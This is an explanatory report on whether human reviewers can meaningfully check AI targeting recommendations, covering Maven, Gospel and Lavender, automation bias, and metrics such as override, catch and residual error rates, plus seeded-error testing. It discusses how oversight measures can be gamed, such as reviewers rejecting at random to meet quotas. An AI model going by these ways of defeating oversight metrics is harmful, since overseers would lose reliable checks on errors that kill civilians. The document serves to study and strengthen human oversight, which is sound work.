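# Measuring whether people can meaningfully review AI targeting recommendations

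## AI targeting recommendations and the people who review them

An AI decision support system is software that proposes, ranks or describes targets for people who decide whether to attack. It takes in more drone video, satellite images, intercepted calls and phone locations than a staff could go through, and turns them into something an officer can act on, such as a building marked on a map or a name on a list. A recommendation is any output that a person must accept or reject. Reviewers are the people who accept, reject or return recommendations, and they include analysts, legal advisers and commanders.

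Several armed forces now use such software in combat. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) traces its use by US forces in Iraq and Syria, by Ukraine against Russia, and by Israel in Gaza, where officers were already calling the fighting of May 2021 the first AI war. The United States used it against Iran in 2026. Officials questioned about these systems tend to give the answer that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, wrote in March 2026: "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" (quoted in Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, *Beyond Targeting*, 2026). In his next sentence, Cooper praised AI tools for cutting work that once took hours or days down to seconds. Whether a person can still find a mistake in that work depends on who reviews the target, when, and with what evidence.

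### From sensor to strike

Armed forces name and divide the steps of targeting differently, and staffs often run several at once, but an invented example shows the general order. A drone films lorries backing up to a warehouse on the edge of a town.

An image analyst can do the detection, or a computer-vision model trained on labelled footage can pick out vehicles and buildings. If the model does it, the analyst starts from the model's marks and may never watch the rest of the film. A targeting officer then nominates the warehouse by writing down what the staff think it is (a rocket store), where it is and what a strike would achieve, and adding it to a list of candidates. Software can also do much of this step. It can score and rank the candidates, and a language model can draft the supporting text.

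Other analysts vet the intelligence, and they should look for evidence against the nomination as well as for it. They might check whether intercepted calls point to rockets, or whether a food wholesaler rented the building last year. A decision support system helps by pulling linked records together, but two analysts who draw on the same fused database may believe they have two sources when they have one. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite an estimate that intelligence staff perform 85 to 90 percent of targeting work, so most of the work is done before a commander receives the file to approve or refuse.

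The legal adviser reads that file and assesses whether the facts make the warehouse a lawful target. Specialists choose a weapon, model its blast and estimate how many civilians it would kill or injure, and software can do much of this modelling too. The file then goes to a commander with the authority to approve it, refuse it or send it back; the lawyer normally only advises. Aircrew or gunners carry out the strike, and they may be the last people able to notice a school bus in the yard. Afterwards, analysts study images of the site to judge what the weapon hit, again using software to help compare them.

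US forces work to a 72-hour cycle for planned air strikes, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco. When a target appears suddenly, reviewers consider the same questions in less time, and they are sometimes the same few people who review planned strikes.

An error made early in the targeting process can affect later decisions. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, argue that these systems already play a part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, and that this can constrain human involvement in the legally significant decisions that follow. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body with a special role in the law of war, raises a related concern in its observations on *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a study it commissioned from the researcher Arthur Holland Michel. It warns that one system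 can combine several analyses into a single output, where a person once took part in each analysis. The reviewer then approves or rejects the combined output as a whole.

### The legal duties behind the review

The reviewers' questions come from international humanitarian law, which governs how parties to a war may fight. Distinction requires the parties to direct attacks only at fighters, people taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack when the civilian harm they expect would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. Precautions in attack require them to do everything feasible to verify the target and spare civilians.

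The ICRC holds that under this law people must make the legal determinations themselves, and that neither they nor their commanders can transfer responsibility to a program. It objects to relying on a single output, but not to computer aids as such, since commanders have a duty to weigh the information available to them and software may help with that. In its view, a commander who decided that the warehouse was a military objective based only on one system's label would probably not have met that duty.

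### How a decision support system differs from an autonomous weapon

Once a person activates it, an autonomous weapon selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. A decision support system produces information, and a person must act on it before any force is used. The same computer-vision model could be used in either, to steer a loitering drone's warhead or to draw a box on a screen in a headquarters.

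The difference is real, but it does not show how much of the analysis the software has done. Nadibaidze and colleagues sort decision support systems by function into description, prediction and prescription, and many systems do more than one. For the invented warehouse, description would mean marking each lorry in the image, prediction would mean estimating the probability that the building holds rockets, and prescription would mean proposing to hit it tonight with a particular bomb. An analyst can check the marks by looking at the image, but checking the probability requires knowing what went into it.

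Older military software was easier to check. A program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed follows fixed rules and returns the same answer for the same input, so an officer can redo the calculation. A machine-learning system builds its own rules from training data, and the ICRC notes that its assumptions become harder to show to the user as the task grows more complex. A user may therefore be unable to assess the output even if they want to.

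### Maven Smart System

The best-known American system grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in April 2017 to sort drone video that analysts had been reviewing manually. Google worked on the project but let its contract lapse after staff protested in 2018. The data company Palantir later built Maven Smart System, the interface through which officers now see the results.

The system combines drone video, satellite images, infrared and multispectral sensor data, and geolocation tags. The user sees a map. Nadibaidze and colleagues describe a display in which yellow boxes mark potential targets, such as ships or military bases, and blue boxes mark places that forces must not strike, such as civilian infrastructure. The Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, who wrote a book on the project, described it slightly differently in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, as "Google Earth for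 war", with white dots that each give an elevation, a coordinate, what is at the spot and whether it is friendly or hostile. The software also helps pair targets with weapons. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that every US combatant command uses the system, that it was used in the campaign against Iran, and that it now combines computer vision with a large language model, Anthropic's Claude.

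A dot marked hostile may not settle the question of distinction, which is whether a target is military or civilian. According to Manson's history of the project, Microsoft found the finer categories too hard for its model in an early phase and settled for two, people and vehicles. A reviewer can't tell from the label "person" whether someone is a fighter, or even an adult. Manson stresses that the case is old and that the models have improved since. Reviewers still have to work out for themselves whatever the label leaves out.

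US officials say that people check Maven's output. After American aircraft struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in February 2024, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer at Central Command, said that Maven had helped find potential targets but had not made the decisions to strike, and that people had double-checked its recommendations. Outsiders know little about how people checked them. Nadibaidze and colleagues caution that it is hard to establish a system's role in any particular use of force without privileged access. In spring 2026, the Pentagon was itself investigating whether Maven had contributed to the strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran.

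### Gospel and Lavender

More is publicly known about two Israeli systems because officers who worked with them talked to journalists. Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) recommends buildings and other structures as targets, while Lavender marks people. A third tool, Where's Daddy, reportedly tracked people already on a target list and showed when they entered their homes.

Gospel became widely known in November 2023 through an investigation by the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call. One source described a factory-like process in which staff had no time to look deeply into each target and superiors judged them by how many targets they produced. Other personnel reviewed the targets before an attack but did not need to spend long on them. Sources differ on which conflict the most repeated figure about Gospel, 100 new targets a day, refers to. Kozlovski (2024),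 in *When Algorithms Decide Who is a Target*, applies it to the war that began in October 2023. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) traces it to Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, who was speaking of the operation of May 2021. Either way, it is the number of targets nominated, not the number the air force struck.

*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024) followed in April 2024 and drew on the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. By their account, the Lavender system processed surveillance data on Gaza's 2.3 million inhabitants. It had learned the characteristics of known members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, looked for similar characteristics in everyone else, and gave each person a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a member. In the first weeks of the war it marked as many as 37,000 people.

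Fortune (2024) recounts that the army had historically allowed an assassination only after a thorough assessment found the target to be a senior operative. Staff also confirmed the person's address and worked out when he was at home. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, the officers said, the army extended such strikes to junior members, and Lavender supplied the names. Intelligence staff first checked a random sample by hand. According to a passage of the investigation reposted by the website iSideWith, the sample contained several hundred targets, and Lavender was 90 percent accurate in identifying a person's affiliation with Hamas. Based on that result, the army approved general use of the lists about two weeks into the war.

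From then on, according to the extract in Longreads (2024), officers had no duty to check thoroughly why the machine had chosen someone or to examine the raw intelligence. One source said he normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, to make sure the person was male. TRT World's *Israel's AI system 'Lavender' decides who lives and dies in Gaza* quotes an officer who handled dozens of targets a day and said he added nothing except "a stamp of approval". Another, whom Common Dreams identifies only as B., said the review took a few seconds and that staff made checks at first but later came to rely on the system. The officers worked this way although they knew that Lavender made what they regarded as errors in about 10 percent of cases and sometimes marked people with only a loose connection to a militant group.

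If the account is accurate, the check could catch very few errors. It would stop a strike if the name or phone turned out to belong to a woman, but not if the system had marked a man because he borrowed a relative's phone.

The 10 percent figure is a claim about the system error rate, the share of recommendations that are wrong before any human review. It does not measure how many of those errors the officers caught. If the rate held across all 37,000 names, about 3,700 of them would have been mistakes, but nobody has shown that it held. Sampling error is the smaller problem, because a random sample of 300 would fix a 90 percent result to within about three and a half percentage points either way. The larger problem is what the checkers counted as correct. Hamas governed Gaza as well as fighting from it, so a man could be affiliated with Hamas without belonging to its armed wing, and could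 be a civilian whom no one may lawfully attack.

### The Israeli military's reply

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected the central claims in a statement to the Guardian, which had received the officers' accounts from +972. AI Incident Database's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024) reproduces the statement in full. The IDF called some of the claims baseless and said that others rested on a flawed understanding of its directives and of international law. It said it uses no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. The IDF described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, so that analysts have current information on members of armed groups, and said the database is "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack".

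The IDF also described its review steps. Analysts must examine each identified target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and further restrictions in IDF directives. Each target also requires an individual assessment of the expected military advantage and civilian harm. Commanders judge proportionality on the information they have before the strike. Two sources in the investigation alleged that early rules allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for one junior operative. The IDF said it makes no such categorical assessments, and "outright" rejected the claim of any policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes.

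In June 2024 the military published a longer explanation that also covered Gospel. It described both systems as tools that help analysts cross-reference existing intelligence. The military said that Gospel points analysts to objects with a possible link to armed groups, that analysts must then investigate for themselves and get an authorised officer's approval, and that operational and legal teams also examine the suggestions.

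Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds the two accounts at least partly compatible. In both, software looks at the data first and a person follows, and the open question is how much vetting that person does. The military was describing what its directives require and the officers were describing what they did on shift, so a rule requiring independent examination can coexist with a habit of 20-second reviews. The accounts still contradict each other on whether Lavender scored people for likely membership and whether the army approved wholesale use of Lavender's lists.

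No outsider has been able to settle these points. Dozens of outlets carried the Lavender story, but most of the coverage relies on the same six anonymous officers. The 20-second figure is one officer's estimate of his own review time, and nobody outside the army has checked it against a log. No independent body has audited the error rate either. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four Israeli digital tools and concluded that they rely on faulty data and inexact approximations, which bears on how often such systems go wrong but not on how reviewers behave. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, judges that the evidence points to speed being favoured over accuracy, but concedes that no one can fully assess the claims unless the IDF open their systems. Outsiders can't test the military's own account any better, so it needs to be treated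 with the same caution.

### What a human approval leaves open

The officer who called himself a stamp of approval and the IDF both say that a person approved the strikes before the bombs fell. The assurance that a human approves every strike can therefore be true whether or not the review could have stopped an error.

Human review may not be meaningful because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without adequate checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. According to the ICRC, people are especially prone to it when the output fits what they already expect. For example, an analyst who has spent a week looking for rocket stores may stop checking once the screen marks a warehouse as one, both because the label comes from a machine and because it matches what the analyst expected to find.

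This bias does not explain every approval given without meaningful review. The officers in the Lavender reporting said nobody required them to look further, and one told the journalists, in a remark Ynetnews repeated, that superiors were always pressing for more targets. A reviewer in that position may distrust the system and still approve its recommendations. Another may have doubts and time to check them, but no access to the intercept that would show the mistake. Training against overtrust would do little to help either reviewer.

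Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, goes further and argues that the software made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. This is a polemical reading of the Gaza campaign, and it assumes much that the IDF denies. But software could create that appearance even if nobody acted in bad faith. In the invented warehouse case, the file would carry the names of an analyst, a lawyer and a commander whether they had spent a day on it or 20 seconds.

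## What a measure of meaningful review has to capture

An assessor needs a definition of review with countable parts to tell a careful review of the warehouse file from a hasty one. Review is meaningful when reviewers can detect a wrong recommendation, can act on what they find, and do so often enough to change outcomes. Their ability to detect and act depends on their working conditions, mainly time, information, competence and authority. How often they do so is a matter of performance, and the simplest measure is how many wrong recommendations they stop.

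### Conditions and performance

Conditions are the easier of the two to inspect. In the warehouse case, an inspector could check them without knowing whether the building really held rockets. The inspector could look up how long the analyst had the file open, whether she could see the lease and the intercepts as well as the marked image, whether anyone had trained her to read them, and whether she could send the file back without a superior's consent.

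For the same reason, inspecting the conditions of review can't show that reviewers catch errors. An analyst with two free hours, a full file and the authority to refuse may still glance at the screen and approve, out of automation bias or because it is late. She may also check the recommendation carefully against an outdated record and reach the wrong decision.

Performance figures can also be misleading when the test differs from real use. If reviewers in an exercise stop nine out of ten wrong recommendations with an hour for each file, an assessor learns little about how well they would do with a minute. The mix of errors in the test matters too. The Lavender officers described checking that the target was male, and that check would get a perfect score on a test made up entirely of women's names.

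A poor score also doesn't show why review is failing. Suppose analysts notice 70 of 100 wrong recommendations, but a superior who wants more targets talks them out of 30 of their objections, so the unit stops 40. An assessor who sees only that number might order training the analysts don't need. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework that grew out of a 2025 seminar at the German computer science centre Dagstuhl, distinguishes the understanding overseers need to recognise when they should act from the control they need to do it. To find out which is missing, an assessor has to record what reviewers noticed separately from what they stopped.

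### Why the override rate fails

The easiest figure for armed forces to produce is the override rate, the share of all recommendations, right or wrong, that reviewers reject. They can calculate it from any log of approvals and refusals. A spokesman responding to an accusation of rubber-stamping could say that officers reject one target in twenty, which would sound like evidence of scrutiny.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and two reviewers each reject 50. Reviewer A rejects at random and catches about 5 of the wrong ones. Reviewer B has read the files and catches 40.

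| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 5 | 40 |
| Correct recommendations rejected | 45 | 10 |
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Catch rate | 5% | 40% |
| False rejection rate | 5% | 1.1% |
| Wrong recommendations among the 950 approved | 95 | 60 |
| Residual error rate | 10% | 6.3% |

The catch rate is the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers reject or return, and the false rejection rate is the share of correct recommendations that they reject. The residual error rate is the share of approved recommendations that are wrong. Reviewer A's 50 refusals did not lower the error rate, since a tenth of the approved recommendations are wrong, the same share as before the review. Reviewer B removed 40 errors, but an auditor who has only the override log can't distinguish the two reviewers.

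One suggested fix is to compare the override rate with the machine's measured error rate, as *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes for people who supervise AI in software security. The paper rightly points out that an operator who never overrides a machine that is sometimes wrong is not reviewing. But the two rates can match even when the operator misses most of the errors. If A rejected 100 recommendations at random instead of 50, the override rate would equal the system error rate of 10 percent, and about 90 of the 900 approvals would still be wrong.

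The share of system errors that reviewers catch can't exceed the override rate divided by the system's error rate, because reviewers can't catch more errors than the number of recommendations they reject. If they override 2 percent of recommendations and 10 percent are wrong, they catch at most one error in five. An assessor can therefore use a low override rate as evidence against a unit, but can't use a high one as evidence in its favour.

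### Working out the residual error rate

Call the system error rate e, the catch rate c and the false rejection rate f. The chance that a recommendation is wrong and gets approved is e(1 − c). The chance that it is correct and gets approved is (1 − e)(1 − f). The residual error rate is the wrong approvals as a share of all approvals:

residual error rate = e(1 − c) / (e(1 − c) + (1 − e)(1 − f))

For reviewer B that is 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.89), or 6.3 percent. If c equals f, the formula gives e, whatever value c and f share. A reviewer who rejects 90 percent of wrong recommendations and 90 percent of correct ones has a high catch rate but leaves the proportion of errors among the approvals unchanged. Review lowers that proportion only when reviewers reject wrong recommendations at a higher rate than correct ones. False rejections are also harmful in themselves, because a rocket store that a reviewer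 wrongly rejects as a target can go on supplying rockets.

The residual error rate depends heavily on the system's accuracy. If reviewer B worked the same way with a system that was wrong 1 percent of the time, the residual error rate would fall to about 0.6 percent. With a system that was wrong 30 percent of the time, it would rise to about 21 percent. A force that reports that fewer than 1 percent of its approved targets are wrong may therefore have good reviewers, or it may have an accurate system and reviewers who do nothing. An assessor needs the catch and false rejection rates to judge the reviewers' work, and the residual error rate to judge the risk to the people targeted.

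All three together still leave out scale and harm. If the software proposes 10,000 targets instead of 1,000 and every rate stays the same, B's 60 wrong approvals become 600. An error about an empty shed also counts the same as an error about an occupied block of flats. Gaube and colleagues define the effectiveness of oversight by how far it reduces both the likelihood and the severity of harm. By that definition, a reviewer who misses five sheds may be doing better than one who misses a single block of flats. Reporting the rates separately for different classes of target would at least show when a reviewer does well on sheds but badly on blocks of flats.

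Gaube and colleagues also distinguish three ways for oversight to work, each more demanding than the last. In a handover, people take control when the system fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, they spot inadequate outputs and decide whether to override them. In synergy, they overrule the system when it is wrong and rely on it when it is right, well enough that people and software together do better than either alone. To claim synergy for B, an assessor would need to know how often analysts go wrong without the software, which few discussions of targeting mention. If analysts alone would nominate wrong targets 5 percent of the time, B's 6.3 percent is better than the software alone but worse than the analysts alone.

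### Reviewers who miss the same errors

Several people review a targeting file, but they may tend to miss the same errors if they rely on one fused database. If an analyst, a lawyer and a commander would each catch 40 percent of wrong recommendations when reviewing alone, and their misses are independent, then 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22 percent, should get past all three. The share is higher when they tend to miss the same ones.

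The same problem arises between the software and a single reviewer. Ghanem gives a formula for it, adapted from Eckhardt and Lee's 1985 study of why separately written programs fail together. If b is the chance that the software errs on a particular case, and t is the chance that the reviewer misses the error, then the share of cases that end in an undetected error is the average of b times the average of t, plus the covariance of b and t. The covariance is positive when the cases that are hard for the software are also hard for the reviewer.

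Multiplying the software's average error rate by the reviewer's average miss rate can understate how often errors go undetected. In an invented example, half the cases are easy, and on those the software errs 2 percent of the time and the reviewer misses 20 percent of its errors. The other half are hard, perhaps because the street is crowded, and on those the software errs 18 percent of the time and the reviewer misses 80 percent of its errors. The average error rate is 10 percent and the average miss rate is 50 percent, so multiplying them predicts undetected errors in 5 percent of cases. The true figure is 7.4 percent, because most of the errors occur in the hard cases, where the reviewer misses a larger share of them.

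Ghanem divides the true figure by the predicted one, which here gives about 1.5, and treats any value above 1 as correlated failure. The ratio matters to anyone who tests reviewers with seeded errors, which are recommendations the testers know to be wrong and mix in with the others. This reviewer would catch 50 percent of seeded errors spread evenly over easy and hard cases, but catches 26 percent of the errors the software actually makes.

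### Tracking, tracing and the TNO experiment

Much of the writing on human control starts from the phrase "meaningful human control" rather than from error rates. The phrase came out of the debate on autonomous weapons, and critics have called it ill-defined. The philosophers Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven proposed two necessary conditions for it, and Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, tried to turn these into properties that engineers could build.

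The tracking condition requires a system of people and software to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues compare this to a thermometer, whose mercury responds to temperature but not to humidity. The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or interacts with the system to have a proper moral and technical understanding of it. The system's behaviour, capabilities and possible effects must also be traceable to that understanding.

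An assessor could test tracking by giving officers two versions of the warehouse file, identical except that one contains an intercept about families sheltering inside. If the officers make the same decisions with both versions, information that ought to matter isn't affecting them. Tracing is a weaker requirement for targeting than it sounds, because on a literal reading one engineer at the contractor could satisfy it while the officer approving the strike understood nothing. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues partly close that gap with a further property, that the responsibility attributed to a person should be commensurate with that person's ability and authority to control the system. An analyst who wasn't allowed to see the intercept would then carry little of the blame for missing what was in it.

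Researchers at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, tried to quantify meaningful human control. Their paper, *Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming* (Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues, 2025), splits it into three components. Subjective control is how much people feel in control, normative control is how closely the team's decisions follow an authority's guidelines, and moral control is how closely those decisions match the person's own values.

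The experiment took place in February 2021, when Dutch hospitals feared they would have to ration care. Twenty-one volunteers with no medical background played a physician in a simulated emergency unit. Patients arrived in a rush, and each had to go to intensive care (three beds), a ward (six beds), or home. The volunteers first triaged 16 patients alone, then worked through three arrangements in random order, with 16 patients in each. In one, a software agent offered statistics and advice, and the volunteer decided. In another, the volunteer and the agent divided the patients between them. In the third, the agent triaged everyone, following the guidelines and the values the volunteer had stated beforehand.

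The researchers measured subjective control with a questionnaire. They also showed volunteers some of their earlier decisions and asked whether they were content with them. For normative control, a current or former ambulance nurse with over 20 years of experience had marked which decisions would comply with the guidelines for each patient. For moral control, the researchers compared the volunteers' decisions with what they had said about giving priority by age, gender, marital status and profession.

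Overall, 54 percent of the decisions followed the guidelines. Compliance was highest when volunteer and agent divided the patients, and the agent working alone did not do significantly better than the volunteers alone. The volunteers' ratings of their own control did not differ significantly between the arrangements, even though the agent made every decision in one of them. With ratings from only 19 people, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference, but the result still gives little support for asking reviewers whether they feel in control. The scores for moral control were close to zero throughout, and Van den Bosch and colleagues concluded that this measure was not sensitive enough. In their abstract, they call the measures sufficiently sensitive to detect effects of team design, which fits the compliance scores and the volunteers' ratings of moral burden better than the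 ratings of control.

The 54 percent is not an error rate, because the beds ran out and nobody could have followed the guidelines for every patient. The nurse had judged each patient without regard to how many beds were free. Some volunteers kept an intensive care bed back for someone sicker, which counted against them. Anyone who builds a test for targeting reviewers could make the same mistake by having experts write the answer key with no time pressure, then using it to grade officers who had ten minutes and half the intelligence available to the experts.

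Compliance is also weak evidence of control, as Van den Bosch and colleagues acknowledge, because a team can follow the guidelines by coincidence. They did not measure how often volunteers overruled bad advice, which is what an assessor of targeting most needs to know.

Military researchers have also discussed metrics for human control, including at a NATO research workshop, HFM-322. Gaube and colleagues cite a NATO report by Draper and van Diggelen as a sign of the depth of the military discussion. But Van den Bosch and colleagues think the debate on meaningful human control still lacks a shared definition and concrete, testable requirements.

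### An indicator for each condition

Ghanem's paper comes closer to something an inspector could use in a headquarters. It lists seven conditions for effective human oversight and pairs each with an indicator. The last column of the table below applies them to targeting.

| Condition | Ghanem's indicator | What can still go wrong in targeting |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Catch rate on seeded faults without the machine's help | The skill disappears once the machine's answer is on the screen |
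| Time | Median review time against the time available; length of the queue | Reviewers rush the few hardest cases, which barely moves the median |
| Information | Audit of decision records for missing fields | Every field is full and one of them is wrong |
| Judgement before verdict | Share of decisions in which reviewers recorded a view before seeing the machine's; rate of disagreement | Reviewers enter a token view to satisfy the log |
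| Vigilance | Catch rate on seeded faults over time; override rate against the machine's error rate | Reviewers reject at random to keep their numbers up |
| Organisational independence | Reporting lines; register of conflicts of interest | Superiors press informally for more targets |
| Halt authority | Time needed to halt in exercises; log of drills | Nobody dares to use the authority during an offensive |

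The list mixes conditions for review with measures of performance. That makes sense for competence, because watching someone find a mistake is better evidence of it than a certificate. Some of the other indicators are only as reliable as the paperwork they are based on.

Of the items on Ghanem's list, getting the reviewer's judgement before they see the machine's verdict is the hardest to apply to targeting. Ghanem's testable hypothesis is that reviewers who see the machine's answer first will share more of its errors. In targeting, the file usually exists because the software nominated the building, so the analyst knows the verdict before opening it. To get an independent judgement, a unit would have to mix in buildings the software had passed over and hide which were which. Ghanem's paper is conceptual, reports no new experiment and concerns software security, so the list is not a validated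 instrument for targeting.

### How much of the decision is human

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) uses information theory to quantify human responsibility in work shared with a machine. The model has four steps: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. It treats the person and the machine as equal components of one system, and human responsibility depends on how designers have divided the steps between them.

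A much simplified case shows what a measure of this kind responds to. Information theory expresses uncertainty as entropy, in bits. A fair coin toss has 1 bit and a foregone conclusion has none. Let Y be the machine's verdict and Z the final decision. If anyone who knows Y can predict Z perfectly, the person in between has added nothing. Whatever uncertainty about Z remains can stand for the person's contribution:

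human share = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Here H(Z) is the entropy of the final decision, and H(Z | Y) is the entropy that remains once the software's verdict is known. Suppose the software examines 1,000 buildings and marks half of them as targets. An officer who always follows it has a share of zero. An officer who reverses 10 percent of its verdicts, equally in both directions, leaves 0.47 of 1 bit of entropy, a share of 47 percent. An officer who ignores the software and tosses a coin has a share of 100 percent.

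A reviewer who tosses a coin gets the full share of responsibility but is useless as a check. The share is the same whether the officer's reversals correct errors or introduce them, so it can't replace a measure of how many errors the officer catches. It also can't distinguish between reviewers who see only the buildings that the software has marked. The machine's verdict is then always yes, so knowing it removes no uncertainty about their decisions, and reviewers A and B both get 100 percent. An assessor would have to include buildings that the software rejected, or use something finer than a yes or no, such as the score that Lavender reportedly gave each person.

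The full model is still useful because, unlike the error rates, it covers the steps before the decision. An officer can be entirely free to reject the warehouse as a target but still contribute very little if a machine gathered and analysed everything they know about it.

### Whether numbers displace judgement

Jessica Dorsey, a legal scholar, gives a serious reason to doubt that more measurement is a good thing. *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting* (Dorsey, 2025) argues that over-reliance on computational models can displace the contextual, qualitative judgement that a lawful proportionality assessment requires, and may make civilian harm seem normal. Dorsey traces this reliance back to the Vietnam War, when American staff scored hamlets on factors such as enemy presence and government control. Subjective inputs and manipulated data undermined those scores.

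Dorsey's key example is the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, which was in use long before today's software. It is a threshold of expected civilian deaths below which a commander may approve a strike without asking anyone higher. Her policy note *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025) argues that the threshold, formally a rule about who decides, also changes how they decide. The figure anchors later judgements, and commanders risk signing off on a calculation when they should be weighing each case afresh.

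Dorsey objects to using numbers in the decision to attack, but her argument also applies to testing the reviewers. If a command told its units to override at least 5 percent of recommendations, reviewers who had overridden too few by the end of the month could make up the difference as reviewer A did. If it certified a unit for catching 90 percent of seeded errors, a commander might take that unit's approval as proof that a strike was lawful and examine the file less carefully. The incentives are easy to see, but whether staffs would behave this way is an empirical question. Dorsey argues from history, law and research on cognitive bias, without an experiment of her own.

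The objection is strongest where nobody can write an answer key, as when judging whether the expected death of ten civilians is excessive in relation to the destruction of a rocket store. The legal standard is what a reasonable military commander would decide, meaning a trained and competent one in similar conditions, acting in good faith on the information available at the time. Two such commanders can disagree. A catch rate for proportionality would therefore require someone to set the right answer, and the test would then reward officers for agreeing with that person. In the TNO experiment, one nurse set the right answers, and Van den Bosch and colleagues acknowledge that several experts would have been better.

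The same legal standard separates wrong approvals from unlawful ones. A commander might approve a strike on a building that every available source shows to be a rocket store, and learn afterwards that it held grain. That approval counts towards the residual error rate, but the commander has not necessarily broken the law. A strike on a correctly identified target can also be unlawful if the harm to civilians nearby is excessive.

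Much of what reviewers check, however, has a right answer, such as when an image was taken, whether a phone belongs to the man on the list or to his cousin, and whether there is a clinic on the ground floor. Testers can know these facts in advance and count how often reviewers get them right without displacing anyone's legal judgement. Dorsey's argument gives no reason not to count these errors. In her view, the duty of precaution requires assessment after a strike, so that later decisions can benefit from it.

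A small part of proportionality review can be measured too. An assessor can change the estimate of people in the building from 2 to 40 and see whether the commander reconsiders, or check whether the written reasons mention the school next door. These tests, which borrow the idea of tracking, show whether the relevant facts reached the commander. They don't grade the decision itself, and they can't show whether the commander gave those 40 lives their proper weight or decided in good faith. Experienced lawyers and commanders have to judge that by reading the reasons and arguing about them. If two of them disagree over whether the harm was excessive, the assessor should record the disagreement and count neither view as an error.

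## Testing whether reviewers catch wrong recommendations

A unit can't calculate its catch rate from everyday records, because nobody knows at the moment of approval which recommendations are wrong. In a seeded-error test, the testers put mistakes into some of the files, so they know which ones are wrong. They then count how many altered files and how many correct files the reviewers reject or return.

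Airports have tested baggage screeners in a similar way since at least 2005, and researchers have planted errors for radiologists, teachers and people supervising software agents. There is less evidence on soldiers. In the closest experiment, cadets identified aircraft, a much simpler task than reviewing a targeting file.

### Building cases with a known answer

Testers should start from the ways in which targeting files go wrong. Here are four of them, applied to the invented warehouse.

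| Type of error | What the testers change | What a careful reviewer could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Stale data | They swap the latest drone image for one taken three weeks earlier | The date on the image, or later footage of an empty yard |
| Wrong identity | They attach calls from a phone that belongs to the tenant's cousin | The subscriber record, which names the cousin |
| Missed civilians | They lower the estimate of people inside from 40 to 2 | Night footage of families going in |
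| Unsupported inference | They add a line claiming that intercepts confirm rockets | Transcripts that mention only "deliveries" |

Every planted error needs evidence the reviewer can find. If the testers also deleted the night footage, nobody could catch the false estimate, and a miss would show only that the file was incomplete. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) planted 34 wrong scores in an AI system's assessments of teaching videos. They discarded 8, either because experts disagreed about the right score or because spotting the error took knowledge that the video didn't supply.

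*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for testing AI judgement in science, describes a procedure that would also suit targeting. Testers first establish the answer independently, then keep a verified reference copy and introduce one known change. For the warehouse, people who won't take the test would establish the answer from evidence outside the file, such as an inspection after troops had reached the building. Testers make only one change so that they know what a reviewer is objecting to. They can also give half the reviewers the altered file and the other half the original. If both groups reject the recommendation equally often, something other than the planted error is causing the rejections.

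The protocol also asks the person checking to locate the fault by quoting the evidence, and a targeting test could do the same. Suppose the planted error is an old photograph, and an officer rejects the warehouse because "the area looks residential". The officer has prevented a wrong strike by luck. Testers should count this as a catch, because the outcome is what matters to the people inside, but they should separately record how many reviewers found the actual mistake.

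### Running the test where no strike can follow

Airports can test screeners with fake bombs during normal work because missing one harms nobody. A reviewer who misses an error planted in a live targeting queue, however, has approved an attack on the wrong building. Testers could add a safeguard to stop that approval from reaching the aircrew, but it would have to work every time, even when another headquarters has already copied the coordinates.

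The test therefore belongs in an exercise, or in a separate queue with the same screens and file formats but no connection to the units that carry out strikes. Giving the test targets coordinates on a training range would add a second safeguard. Afterwards, the testers have to remove every invented intercept and altered image from the shared databases, or an analyst may find one months later and mistake it for real evidence.

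The time allowed and the length of the queue should match a normal shift. The proportion of errors should match too, because people miss rare things more often than common ones. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) reviews the research on this prevalence effect. In one artificial baggage-screening task, cutting the share of bags with a target from 50 percent to 1 percent quadrupled the miss rate. When targets are rare, people require stronger evidence before reporting one, and they declare an image clear sooner.

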